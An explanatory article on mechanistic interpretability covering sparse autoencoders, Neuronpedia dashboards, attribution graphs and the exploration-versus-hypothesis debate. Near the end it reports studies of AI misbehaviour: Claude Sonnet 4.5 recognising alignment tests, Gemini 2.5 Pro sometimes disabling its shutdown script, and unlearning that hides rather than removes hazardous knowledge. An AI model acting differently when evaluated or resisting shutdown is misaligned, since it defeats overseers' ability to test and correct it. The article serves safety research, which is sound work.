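# Interactive Exploration and Hypothesis Testing in Mechanistic Interpretability

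## The parts of a model that researchers look at, and two ways of studying them

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs are good. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* likens making sense of those weights to turning a compiled program back into source code. A researcher with access to the model can print every number in it, but it is hard to work out what any of them is for.

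Researchers study the parts of a model in two ways. Some browse neurons, attention maps and learned features in an interactive viewer until they notice something interesting. Others state a hypothesis about how the model does a particular task, then design an experiment that could refute it. Browsing is the older approach. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 looked through the neurons of early language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many of the field's current tools make this kind of browsing faster.

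### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that take in a text and assign a probability to every possible next word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A report about the Impressionists", which a competent model continues with "has" rather than "have", even though the noun right before the verb is plural.

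The text first goes through a tokeniser, which cuts it into tokens: whole words or pieces of words, so that "Impressionists" may become two or three. For each token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each position in the text. Each layer of the network adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a layer makes two additions:

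x′ = x + (output of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the neurons)

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream there, and a key vector from every position up to and including that one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector from each of those positions, sums the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

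In the example, the network has to carry the fact that "report" is singular past "Impressionists" to the end of the phrase. Only attention can do this, since every other operation in the network works on one position at a time. An attention viewer might well show a head whose pattern at the last token falls heavily on "report". That pattern alone doesn't establish that the head makes the verb agree with its subject, because it shows where the head drew from but not what it took or whether any later part of the network used it. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, and a large weight on a tiny vector has very little effect.

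Neurons come next. They sit in a block named the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each one multiplies the running vector by its own set of input weights, sums the result, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. So there are two things to know about a neuron, namely which inputs make its activation large and what it adds when they do. (Many recent models multiply two such sums together, and activations in those models can be strongly negative as well as positive.)

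After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by a matrix that has one column for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, the logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit for "has" is a sum too, with one term from each attention head, one from each block of neurons and one from the original token. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each part directly raised or lowered the logit for "has" relative to "have", which few other architectures make so easy. The calculation misses indirect effects, where a part changes what later parts receive, but it gives the researcher somewhere to start.

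### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This gives a clear answer for some neurons, but many others look polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars.

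*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but in both cases what the neuron adds to the residual stream promotes the token "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, does not mention the name. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on whether the researcher examines its inputs or its output.

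The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others. Any one neuron then overlaps with many of these directions, so it responds to many unrelated things.

A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the model's activations that researchers think stands for something. If features do not line up with neurons, someone has to find them, and the usual instrument is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write h for the vector of activations at one place in the model. The SAE's encoder turns h into a longer vector z, often four to eight times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from z. In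 the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries; Barez and colleagues cite values of k from 32 to 150. Either way, ĥ is a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary is a feature, and its entry in z is that feature's activation.

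This procedure does not take meaning into account, and researchers label the features afterwards. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method of gathering texts on which a feature is active and asking a language model what they share. Its map shows 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. These features belong to the SAE and only approximate what happens in the model. Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may have no causal role, or may be interpretability illusions, which are explanations that look right on the evidence shown but do not describe what the network does.

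Researchers now disagree about superposition. Barez and colleagues treat it as unproven for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and SAEs can find readable features where there is no superposition. Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original evidence from image models, now argues that they misread it and that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. The argument appears in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

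Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) continue to build on the superposition hypothesis in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. Researchers can use SAE features without taking a side, but superposition is not a settled reason to prefer them to neurons.

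### Changing a part and watching the output

The methods described so far are observational, and a unit can be active whenever a topic comes up without affecting what the model writes about it. To find out whether the unit has an effect, researchers intervene. Nanda describes the basic intervention as running the network until it has computed the activation of interest, stopping, changing that activation, and letting the run continue.

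Ablation switches a unit off, most simply by setting its activation or output to zero. Suppose a researcher ablates the head that seemed to carry the information that "report" is singular to the end of the phrase. If the model's margin in favor of "has" stays the same, the result is evidence against the proposed account. It doesn't rule the account out, because another part of the network may have compensated.

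Steering raises or lowers a unit's value. In Hussein and colleagues' example, the researcher raises the entry in z for a feature labeled "cats", runs the altered z through the decoder, and puts the resulting vector back into the model in place of the original. This changes the model's reply.

Patching replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, a model should complete "John and Mary went to the shops, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary". In a second version, Mary gives the milk, so the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the first version, stores the output of one attention head, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the second. If the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary", that head's output carried information about who should receive the milk.

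Barez and colleagues give a score for how far the answer moves:

(patched run − second run) / (first run − second run)

Suppose the measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and it is +3 in the first run and −3 in the second. If patching the head raises the second run's value to +1.5, the score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A score near 1 would mean that patching this head alone carries over nearly all of the difference between the two runs, while a score near 0 would mean that it barely changes the measure.

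### Exploring and testing

The distinction between browsing and testing is much older than neural networks. In the 1970s, the American statistician John Tukey applied it to data in general, using the names exploratory and confirmatory data analysis. Tukey compared exploration to detective work, where the detective may follow any lead for any reason, and confirmation to a trial, where the rules are set before anyone hears the evidence. Tukey argued that science needs both, but that statisticians had come to teach only confirmation, as if hypotheses turned up by themselves.

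Interpretability researchers use "exploratory analysis" to mean looking through data to find a hypothesis, and "hypothesis-driven analysis" to mean stating a prediction before running a test that could refute it.

In 1938, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach named a related distinction, between the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé claimed that he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream doesn't count for or against the structure, which chemists accept because of how benzene behaves in the laboratory. Likewise, a hunch that came from idly scrolling through features can be worth pursuing, but it still needs separate evidence.

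The display that suggested an idea can't also serve as the evidence for it, mostly because the researcher had so many displays to choose from. Suppose a researcher searches all 16,384 features in the Gemma Scope map for one that represents deception, and each feature has a one in a thousand chance of showing examples that look like deception purely by accident. A full search would turn up about sixteen such features, all of which look convincing on the screen, but a researcher who stops at the first won't see the others. On a fresh set of texts, chosen independently, each of the sixteen again has only a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck.

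In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis identified parts of its brain as responding to emotion. The analysis had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research is open to the same kind of mistake, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

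A single project can use both ways of working, sometimes in one afternoon. While browsing, a researcher notices the attention head that draws on "report", which is an exploratory finding. The researcher then writes down a prediction that on two hundred new phrases, each with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb, ablating this head will cut the model's preference for the singular verb by at least half, and ablating heads picked at random will not. Testing that prediction is hypothesis-driven, and the prediction could easily fail. Researchers can report exploratory findings as exploratory, but they mislead readers if they present them as tests, for example by reporting the original phrase as confirmation of the idea it suggested.

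The stakes are highest in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not that it lacks one, so developers have reason to look inside the model for reassurance. A wrong account of what is inside can give false reassurance. If the supposed deception feature responds only to the vocabulary of spy novels, its inactivity during a safety test is no evidence that the model is honest. Researchers can also miss something that is there and leave a hidden behaviour undetected. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received additional training. They also looked at methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks.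 These methods lower the model's score on a test of that knowledge, but most of those they tried appear to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

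## How a dashboard page is made and what it leaves out

Researchers who browse a model's features mostly look at dashboards, pages that each summarise one feature with example texts, some statistics and a label. A searchable collection of dashboards is called a feature browser. One widely used feature browser is Neuronpedia, a free website created by Johnny Lin. Nobody can read a feature's response to millions of words, so whoever builds a dashboard has to pick a few examples to show, and that choice affects what readers think the feature does.

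### From a corpus to twenty examples

The first choice is the corpus, the text to run through the model. A feature for Portuguese contract law will look dead if the corpus contains no Portuguese contracts. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of general text through Google's Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features in a large SAE never activated. The figure was 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length on which the SAE had trained, and 1% with 256-token passages from a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

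A script then runs every passage through the model and the SAE and records the feature's activation at each token. Passages of 128 tokens are also too short to show whether a feature responds when a text returns to something mentioned 500 tokens earlier.

Next, the script sorts the activations and keeps the strongest. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of 10 million tokens, or 10,000 activations. A page with 20 examples, one activation in each, shows only the strongest 0.2%. If those 20 activations come from texts about deception and the other 9,980 come from texts about ordinary contract disputes, the page will look exactly like the page of a deception feature.

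There is still a reasonable case for showing the top examples, because a feature adds its vector to the model's activations in proportion to its own activation, so it contributes most where it activates most strongly. An alternative is to divide the activations into bands by strength and show a random sample from each. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe this sampling method in *circuit-tracer* as the usual procedure and add that the top band is typically the most informative.

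Many pages also include a histogram of how many activations fall into each range of strength. The script draws it from all 10,000 activations, so a reader can see how far the 20 examples are from the typical case, but it doesn't show what the weaker activations are about.

The last statistic concerns the output. The script multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits:

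effect on logits = W_U · d

Here d is the decoder vector and W_U is the output matrix. The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the page lists the highest and lowest, perhaps ten of each. Like the direct calculation for heads and neurons, this one misses indirect effects, so the list is least informative for features early in the model.

The list of promoted tokens is sometimes more useful than the example texts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, looked at a feature that was active on prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation, which have nothing obvious in common. The feature promoted the tokens "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. A reader who saw only the example texts would probably have dismissed the feature as noise.

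### How a language model writes the labels, and what that costs

An SAE can have 131,000 features or more, too many for people to label, so the builders of a browser usually have a language model write the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) made this approach well known. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model and then scored it. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 reached 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

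The labelling model is usually given less information than a visitor to the page sees. In one of the site's current methods, documented in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, it gets 24 tokens around the peak of each example, the token at the peak, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Many of the labels are sensible, such as "browser developer tools", but others are not much help. One feature is labelled "M", apparently because of the first letter of "Monogamy". For another, the model produced hundreds of words of deliberation about possible patterns without reaching an answer, and the site stored all of it as the label.

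The choice of examples also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues gave their labelling model 40 examples of 32 tokens each. When all 40 came from the top of the activation range, the labels were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature responded to at lower strengths. Labels based on examples from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to convey much.

Labelling features has become cheap. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling alone costs $200 per million features.

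Checking a label costs more than writing it. In one relatively cheap test, a language model reads the label and picks out which of 100 texts activate the feature. Running this test on a million features would cost about $5,900 with a Llama model. OpenAI's original test, in which a model uses the label to predict the feature's activation at every token, would cost at least $36,000. The owner of a feature browser can therefore afford to label every feature but may hesitate to pay for scoring the labels, and an unscored label looks as authoritative on the page as a scored one.

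### Reading a Neuronpedia page

Feature 26606 in an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, has a typical page on Neuronpedia. The top of the page shows the feature's label, "references to safety and the concept of being safe in various contexts", and the name of the model that wrote it, GPT-4o mini.

The configuration panel lists most of the choices described above. It shows that the SAE reads the residual stream after the second of six layers, and that the corpus is 32,768 passages of 128 tokens from a collection called the Pile, or about 4.2 million tokens in total. Elsewhere the page gives an activation density of 0.113%, so the feature was active on roughly 4,700 of those tokens.

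Two tables compare the feature with individual "neurons", which for this SAE means single coordinates of the residual stream. The largest coordinate makes up 0.7% of the feature's vector, and no coordinate in the table correlates with the feature above 0.12, so a researcher going through the coordinates one by one would not have found the feature.

The dashboard then lists the output tokens, which the feature makes more likely to come next. The feature promotes "guards" most strongly, and "keeping" is also near the top. Both fit the label because they complete "safeguards" and "safekeeping". But "microwave" and "batteries" are also in the top ten. "Microwave-safe" doesn't explain the first, because "microwave" comes before "safe" in that phrase.

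According to Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, the rest of a page contains the top-activating examples, a comment section, and buttons for voting on a label or adding an alternative. Visitors can also type their own text into a box and see whether the feature activates. The box is probably the most valuable part of the page for a sceptical reader, because it is the only place where someone other than the page's builder chooses the text.

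Pages on the same site can differ a lot in how they were made. One feature of Gemma 2 9B on Neuronpedia is about dashboards. It activates on 0.003% of 3.1 million tokens, or about 94 times, so 20 examples would cover more than a fifth of its activations. The page uses passages of 128 tokens, although the SAE's context size is 1,024. GPT-4o mini labeled the feature "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled it "dashboard". Only the first label would lead a reader to expect that the feature doesn't activate on car dashboards.

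Another page on Neuronpedia, for a feature of Gemma 3 27B, draws instead on about 122 million tokens of chat conversations. It gives the density as 0.000%, which after rounding could still mean as many as 600 activations.

Visitors to Neuronpedia can enter a text, which the site runs through a model to find the features that respond most, or they can search the feature labels by meaning. Label search is only as good as the labels. Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, used it to collect features for everyday concepts, and their query for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News. A feature with a wrong label won't come up when someone searches for what it really does. Yan and colleagues also warn that maps that reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so that similar features appear close together, can separate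 true neighbours and put unrelated features side by side.

The site also has a steering page, where visitors choose a feature and a strength and compare the model's replies. By October 2026, the site held more than five terabytes of data and let visitors search over 50 million features and other vectors from dozens of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Programs can also access all of this. The site now hosts newer tools as well, such as natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into prose.

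### Viewers for neurons and attention heads

Feature browsers borrowed much of their design from earlier neuron viewers. In 2020, OpenAI released *Microscope*, an online collection of pictures of every neuron in a set of well-known image-recognition networks. InfoQ (2020) reports that it covered eight networks and that its pages contain synthetic images showing what a neuron responds to, dataset photographs that activate it strongly, and plots of its response to families of artificial images. Making such pictures for a whole network could take hundreds of hours of GPU time. Once they were online, looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes.

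Microscope also gave every neuron its own link. In OpenAI's example, a researcher suggests that one neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector. Anyone who doubts this can open the pages for all three neurons and see the same evidence as the researcher. That evidence is still selected, but the reader can also look at neighbouring neurons.

OpenAI's 2023 viewer did the same for GPT-2's neurons and included explanations written by GPT-4. It described neurons only by the text that activates them. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron active on full stops might be helping to predict a capital letter or counting sentences, and its examples would look the same either way.

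Attention heads are harder to display because a head's activity is a pattern between pairs of tokens rather than one number per token. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, a tool that displays attention in three views. The first draws lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger attention weights. The second shows a thumbnail of every head in the model, which helps because BERT-Large produces 384 attention patterns for a single input. The third shows the products of query and key entries that add up to an attention score.

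In one of Vig's examples, GPT-2 reads "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by "She" or "He". One head attends strongly from "She" to "nurse", but from "He" it attends more to "doctor". Vig offers this as a possible source of gender bias in the model, and the picture supports no stronger claim. BertViz did not display the value vectors, so it left out what the head copied. The user also had to supply the sentence, and a head that shows a striking pattern on one sentence may behave differently on most others.

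HeadVis, a tool from Anthropic, addresses both problems. It collects each head's strongest attention patterns across a large dataset and calculates which features the head matches and copies (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *HeadVis*). *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Visitors can rank heads by scores such as the induction score, which measures how much a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Ranking by this score finds heads that copy literally, but it can miss heads that match more loosely, such as one that Luger and colleagues found matching line endings by their sound.

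Even with a large dataset, the top examples can omit the behaviour that made a head interesting. Luger and colleagues looked up a head that earlier work had connected with answering multiple-choice questions, but none of its top-activating examples was a multiple-choice question. Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". In its top examples, it appeared to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head stopped attending strongly after 1986.

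### Attribution graphs

Feature browsers and neuron viewers give each unit its own page. An attribution graph instead covers many features at once and shows how they influence one another while the model processes a single prompt. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, a graph may show features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which lead to the answer, "Austin".

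Hanna and colleagues provide an open-source tool for making such graphs. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. The tool fixes the model's attention patterns at their values on this prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the prompt, so the tool can calculate every direct influence exactly.

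The full graph is too dense to read. The user sets how much of the total influence to keep, and the tool removes the rest. One pane of the viewer shows the remaining graph. Clicking a feature shows its strongest inputs and outputs in a second pane and its dashboard in a third. In the last pane, the user collects the important features and merges similar ones into labeled groups called supernodes.

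The graph holds attention patterns fixed by design, so it doesn't show why a head attended where it did, and on some prompts that is the main thing to explain. Transcoders also reconstruct the neurons' output imperfectly. The graph includes the reconstruction error as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. If much of the influence flows from these nodes, the readable part of the graph may miss the mechanism.

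Grouping and labelling a graph by hand takes one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do it for about 5 cents on a small graph and 60 cents on one with about 585 features. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate step 97 times. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five example texts on Neuronpedia and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, so the labels leave out whatever those few examples don't show.

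Patel and colleagues also tried browsing at scale. They labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and looked at ten themselves. In one of the two they present, the model continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the prompt never mentions water. When they let the model carry on, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They read this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. They may be right, but the graph would look much the same if the model merely associated "North Fork" with rivers.

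## Choosing whether to browse or to start from a hypothesis

A researcher with a question about a model has to decide whether to browse features or run an experiment first. Anyone can now search millions of features on a public website in an afternoon, while a careful experiment may take weeks. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) gives the fullest defence of browsing first. Olah and Jermyn, both of Anthropic, argue in it that in a field this young, researchers should take what they see in examples as seriously as measurements, and should keep going back to it.

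### Why Olah and Jermyn would look first

Datasets with nearly identical summary statistics can look very different when plotted. In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets of eleven points each that agree on nearly every standard statistic. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82 and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. On a plot, the first is an ordinary noisy trend, the second is a smooth curve, and the third is a straight line with one point out of place. In the fourth, ten of the points have the same x, and the eleventh produces the whole trend.

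Interpretability researchers also don't know which of their statistics to trust. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, claim that it represents some property, and measure it carefully, with error bars. That care is wasted if the metric doesn't track the property. Their own team made this mistake while experimenting with a "tanh" penalty for training sparse autoencoders. The penalty levels off, so it penalises strong activations little more than moderate ones. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers only realised these were misleading when they inspected the features.

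Google DeepMind's interpretability team also came to regret its metrics. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error was still well above zero, and the team could not say how reducing it affected what an SAE could do. But they drew a different lesson, that they should have tried SAEs on concrete tasks. Anscombe's datasets are a good reason to distrust a poorly understood metric, and browsing is only one remedy.

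The essay's next premise is that nobody yet knows which hypotheses to test. Physicists can design an experiment to test general relativity against a rival theory of gravity because they have only a few serious candidates, which can predict different results for the same measurement. Olah and Jermyn contrast this with a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would not have thought of nuclear physics. They think interpretability is at that stage, since researchers still argue about whether "feature" is the right basic concept.

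The example doesn't clearly favour browsing, because a nineteenth-century physicist with unlimited observations of the Sun would still have lacked the concepts needed to recognise fusion in them. Some questions about models also suggest a hypothesis from the start. A developer who wants to know whether a model can tell when it is being tested already knows what to look for, and can write some prompts that look like tests and others that don't.

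### Patterns too intricate to be noise

Someone who browses without a hypothesis has no significance test to rely on. Olah and Jermyn propose an informal substitute called the signal of structure. This is a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it, so it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands what. Their main example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells, which shows row after row of walled compartments, far more structure than the flare or blur a flawed lens can add.

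They give two examples from neural networks. One is DeepDream, a Google procedure that alters a picture to increase a network's activations, which fills the picture with elaborate shapes. The other is the weights between curve detectors, which are neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges.

According to the essay, a pattern like this holds up even if the researcher cherry-picked it. Hooke's cells would be a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects without reporting them, because no realistic number of attempts would produce the cells by accident. A search through thousands of features, however, can turn up convincing dashboards by accident. Nobody knows how often a dashboard with twenty texts on one theme arises this way, and it may not be rare. Texts about contracts, for example, share a vocabulary, so any direction loosely related to that vocabulary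 will bring up many of them together, and the twenty texts can't be counted as separate coincidences.

A pattern that can't be due to chance may still come from something other than the network. Olah and Jermyn themselves warn about this with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. Some methods produce crisp, detailed maps, but most of the detail comes from the photograph, and some maps barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights. Such a map might still reveal something about the network, but its detail isn't evidence that it does, so the researcher needs another argument or an experiment.

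This caveat covers most of what a feature browser displays. A dashboard combines a corpus, a model, an SAE and usually a second model that writes the label. Text is full of structure before any network processes it. SAE training also pushes nearly every activation to zero, which favours features that respond to a narrow range of texts, whether or not the model uses anything so narrow. The caveat applies much less to the curve-detector weights, because they are numbers stored in the network and can be displayed without any input images. People still decided which neurons to group together and how to arrange the picture.

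Researchers can also misinterpret a real pattern. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could agree that something is there in the curve-detector weights but disagree about how to interpret it. The signal of structure can therefore support, at most, a claim like "this part of the model is organised in some way". Alignment researchers usually want to make stronger claims, such as that a feature represents deception, and these require other evidence. Olah and Jermyn also concede that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

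### The case for tests and benchmarks

Leavitt and Morcos had already argued the other side in 2020, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They thought the field relied too much on intuition, which had sometimes created an illusion of progress. Their case studies were saliency maps and research on single neurons. A saliency map that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog is persuasive because a person would look there too, but that is not evidence of what the network used. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could disprove.

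Other critics worry that without agreed benchmarks, famous laboratories get attention for whatever they publish, while everyone else has to defend their assumptions from scratch. A benchmark gives an unknown researcher with a strange idea a way to get attention, by scoring well on it. These critics cite the enthusiasm for SAEs from mid-2024 to early 2025, when many researchers committed themselves to the method with little experimental evidence that it beat the alternatives. Outsiders' negative results had little effect, but interest fell abruptly after some influential SAE researchers turned critical.

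Benchmarks also have a drawback, because researchers may polish old ideas to raise a score instead of trying new ones. But a field can also stay exploratory for a long time. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism to linguists in 1995 as a "program" rather than a theory, and linguists still joke that it hasn't become one. A compromise would be to let researchers explore as they like, then compare the resulting methods on shared tasks. Such tasks can be quick to build. A small academic team built AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs at steering, in a few months.

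Researchers' expectations may also influence what they find by browsing. SAE training is called unsupervised because nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should learn. A team that doesn't see the features it expected will often change the settings or the training text and try again. Its expectations then shape the dictionary, even though the description of the method doesn't mention them.

The dictionary also has a fixed size. A concept missing from it may still be in the model, and the only way to check with SAEs is to train a different one. By one estimate, the computing time to train the Gemma Scope collection would cost more than $200,000. A researcher with particular concepts in mind could train thousands of small classifiers for less than the cost of one large SAE. Training costs matter less to people who use published SAEs.

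### The gorilla experiment

A small experiment suggests that having a hypothesis can make people miss things. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students a made-up dataset with the body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count for each of 1,786 people, in separate files for men and women.

One group of students received three hypotheses, which were that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and BMI are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The second group received only the question "What do you conclude from the dataset?" Plotting steps against BMI would reveal a picture of a gorilla waving, but students could test all three hypotheses without a plot.

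The students without hypotheses found the gorilla more often, with an odds ratio of 4.8 among 33 students (P = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, which overstates the result, since an odds ratio isn't a ratio of probabilities. If a quarter of the students with hypotheses found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the others did, roughly two and a half times the proportion. With so few students, one sighting more or less would probably have raised P above the usual threshold of 0.05. The students with hypotheses also had a longer assignment, so they may have had less time or patience left for exploring.

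Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) responded sharply to the article in *The data-hypothesis relationship*. They compare the experiment to a magician's misdirection, in which the experimenters hide something, distract people from it, and then reveal what they missed. They also question whether missing the gorilla matters, since a meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud loses nothing of scientific interest, and a gorilla in health data is equally irrelevant to health. They add that a scientific discovery is rarely as easy to recognise in a plot as a gorilla.

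In one study, 83% of expert radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues think the radiologists would presumably have found it if asked to look for anything unusual. That seems right, but it partly supports Yanai and Lercher, because a specific question kept the radiologists from seeing the gorilla.

The deeper objection is that nobody explores data without a hypothesis, because people choose their tools according to what they expect to find. Felin and colleagues count hunches and even statistical tools as early forms of hypothesis, and admit that this may look like stretching the word. In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) argue that it often helps to approach a rich dataset with an open mind, either instead of testing a specific hypothesis or alongside it. Felin, Koenderink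 and colleagues (2021) still disagreed in *Data bias*, repeating that data mean nothing until someone brings a question to them.

The tools researchers browse with limit what they can find. Someone scrolling through SAE features has already assumed that the model's concepts are directions and that only a few are active at a time, so they will miss anything that takes another form. People also recognise features for concepts they already have. If a model uses a concept that people have no word for, the feature's dashboard will probably look like noise.

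### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic do now

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering. It now picks problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are tasks on today's models with a clear success criterion.

Nanda and colleagues illustrate starting from a hypothesis with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They knew what they were looking for, and SAEs did no better than this simple steering method.

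The team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing. When the team already knows what it wants to study, it prefers to build a dataset for that purpose. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

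The team now sets a deadline for exploration and aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to stop every few days and ask whether they have found anything. When the time is up, researchers should try to show that their insight helps with a proxy task. They may extend the deadline once, and they may choose the task after seeing the finding, which makes the test easier to pass. A task chosen to suit a finding can show that the finding is useful, but it's a weak test of whether the finding is true unless the researcher predicts the result in advance and checks it on new data.

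Sometimes researchers can form and test a hypothesis quickly, without examining any activations. The team studied a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. To test this hypothesis, they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model complied every time.

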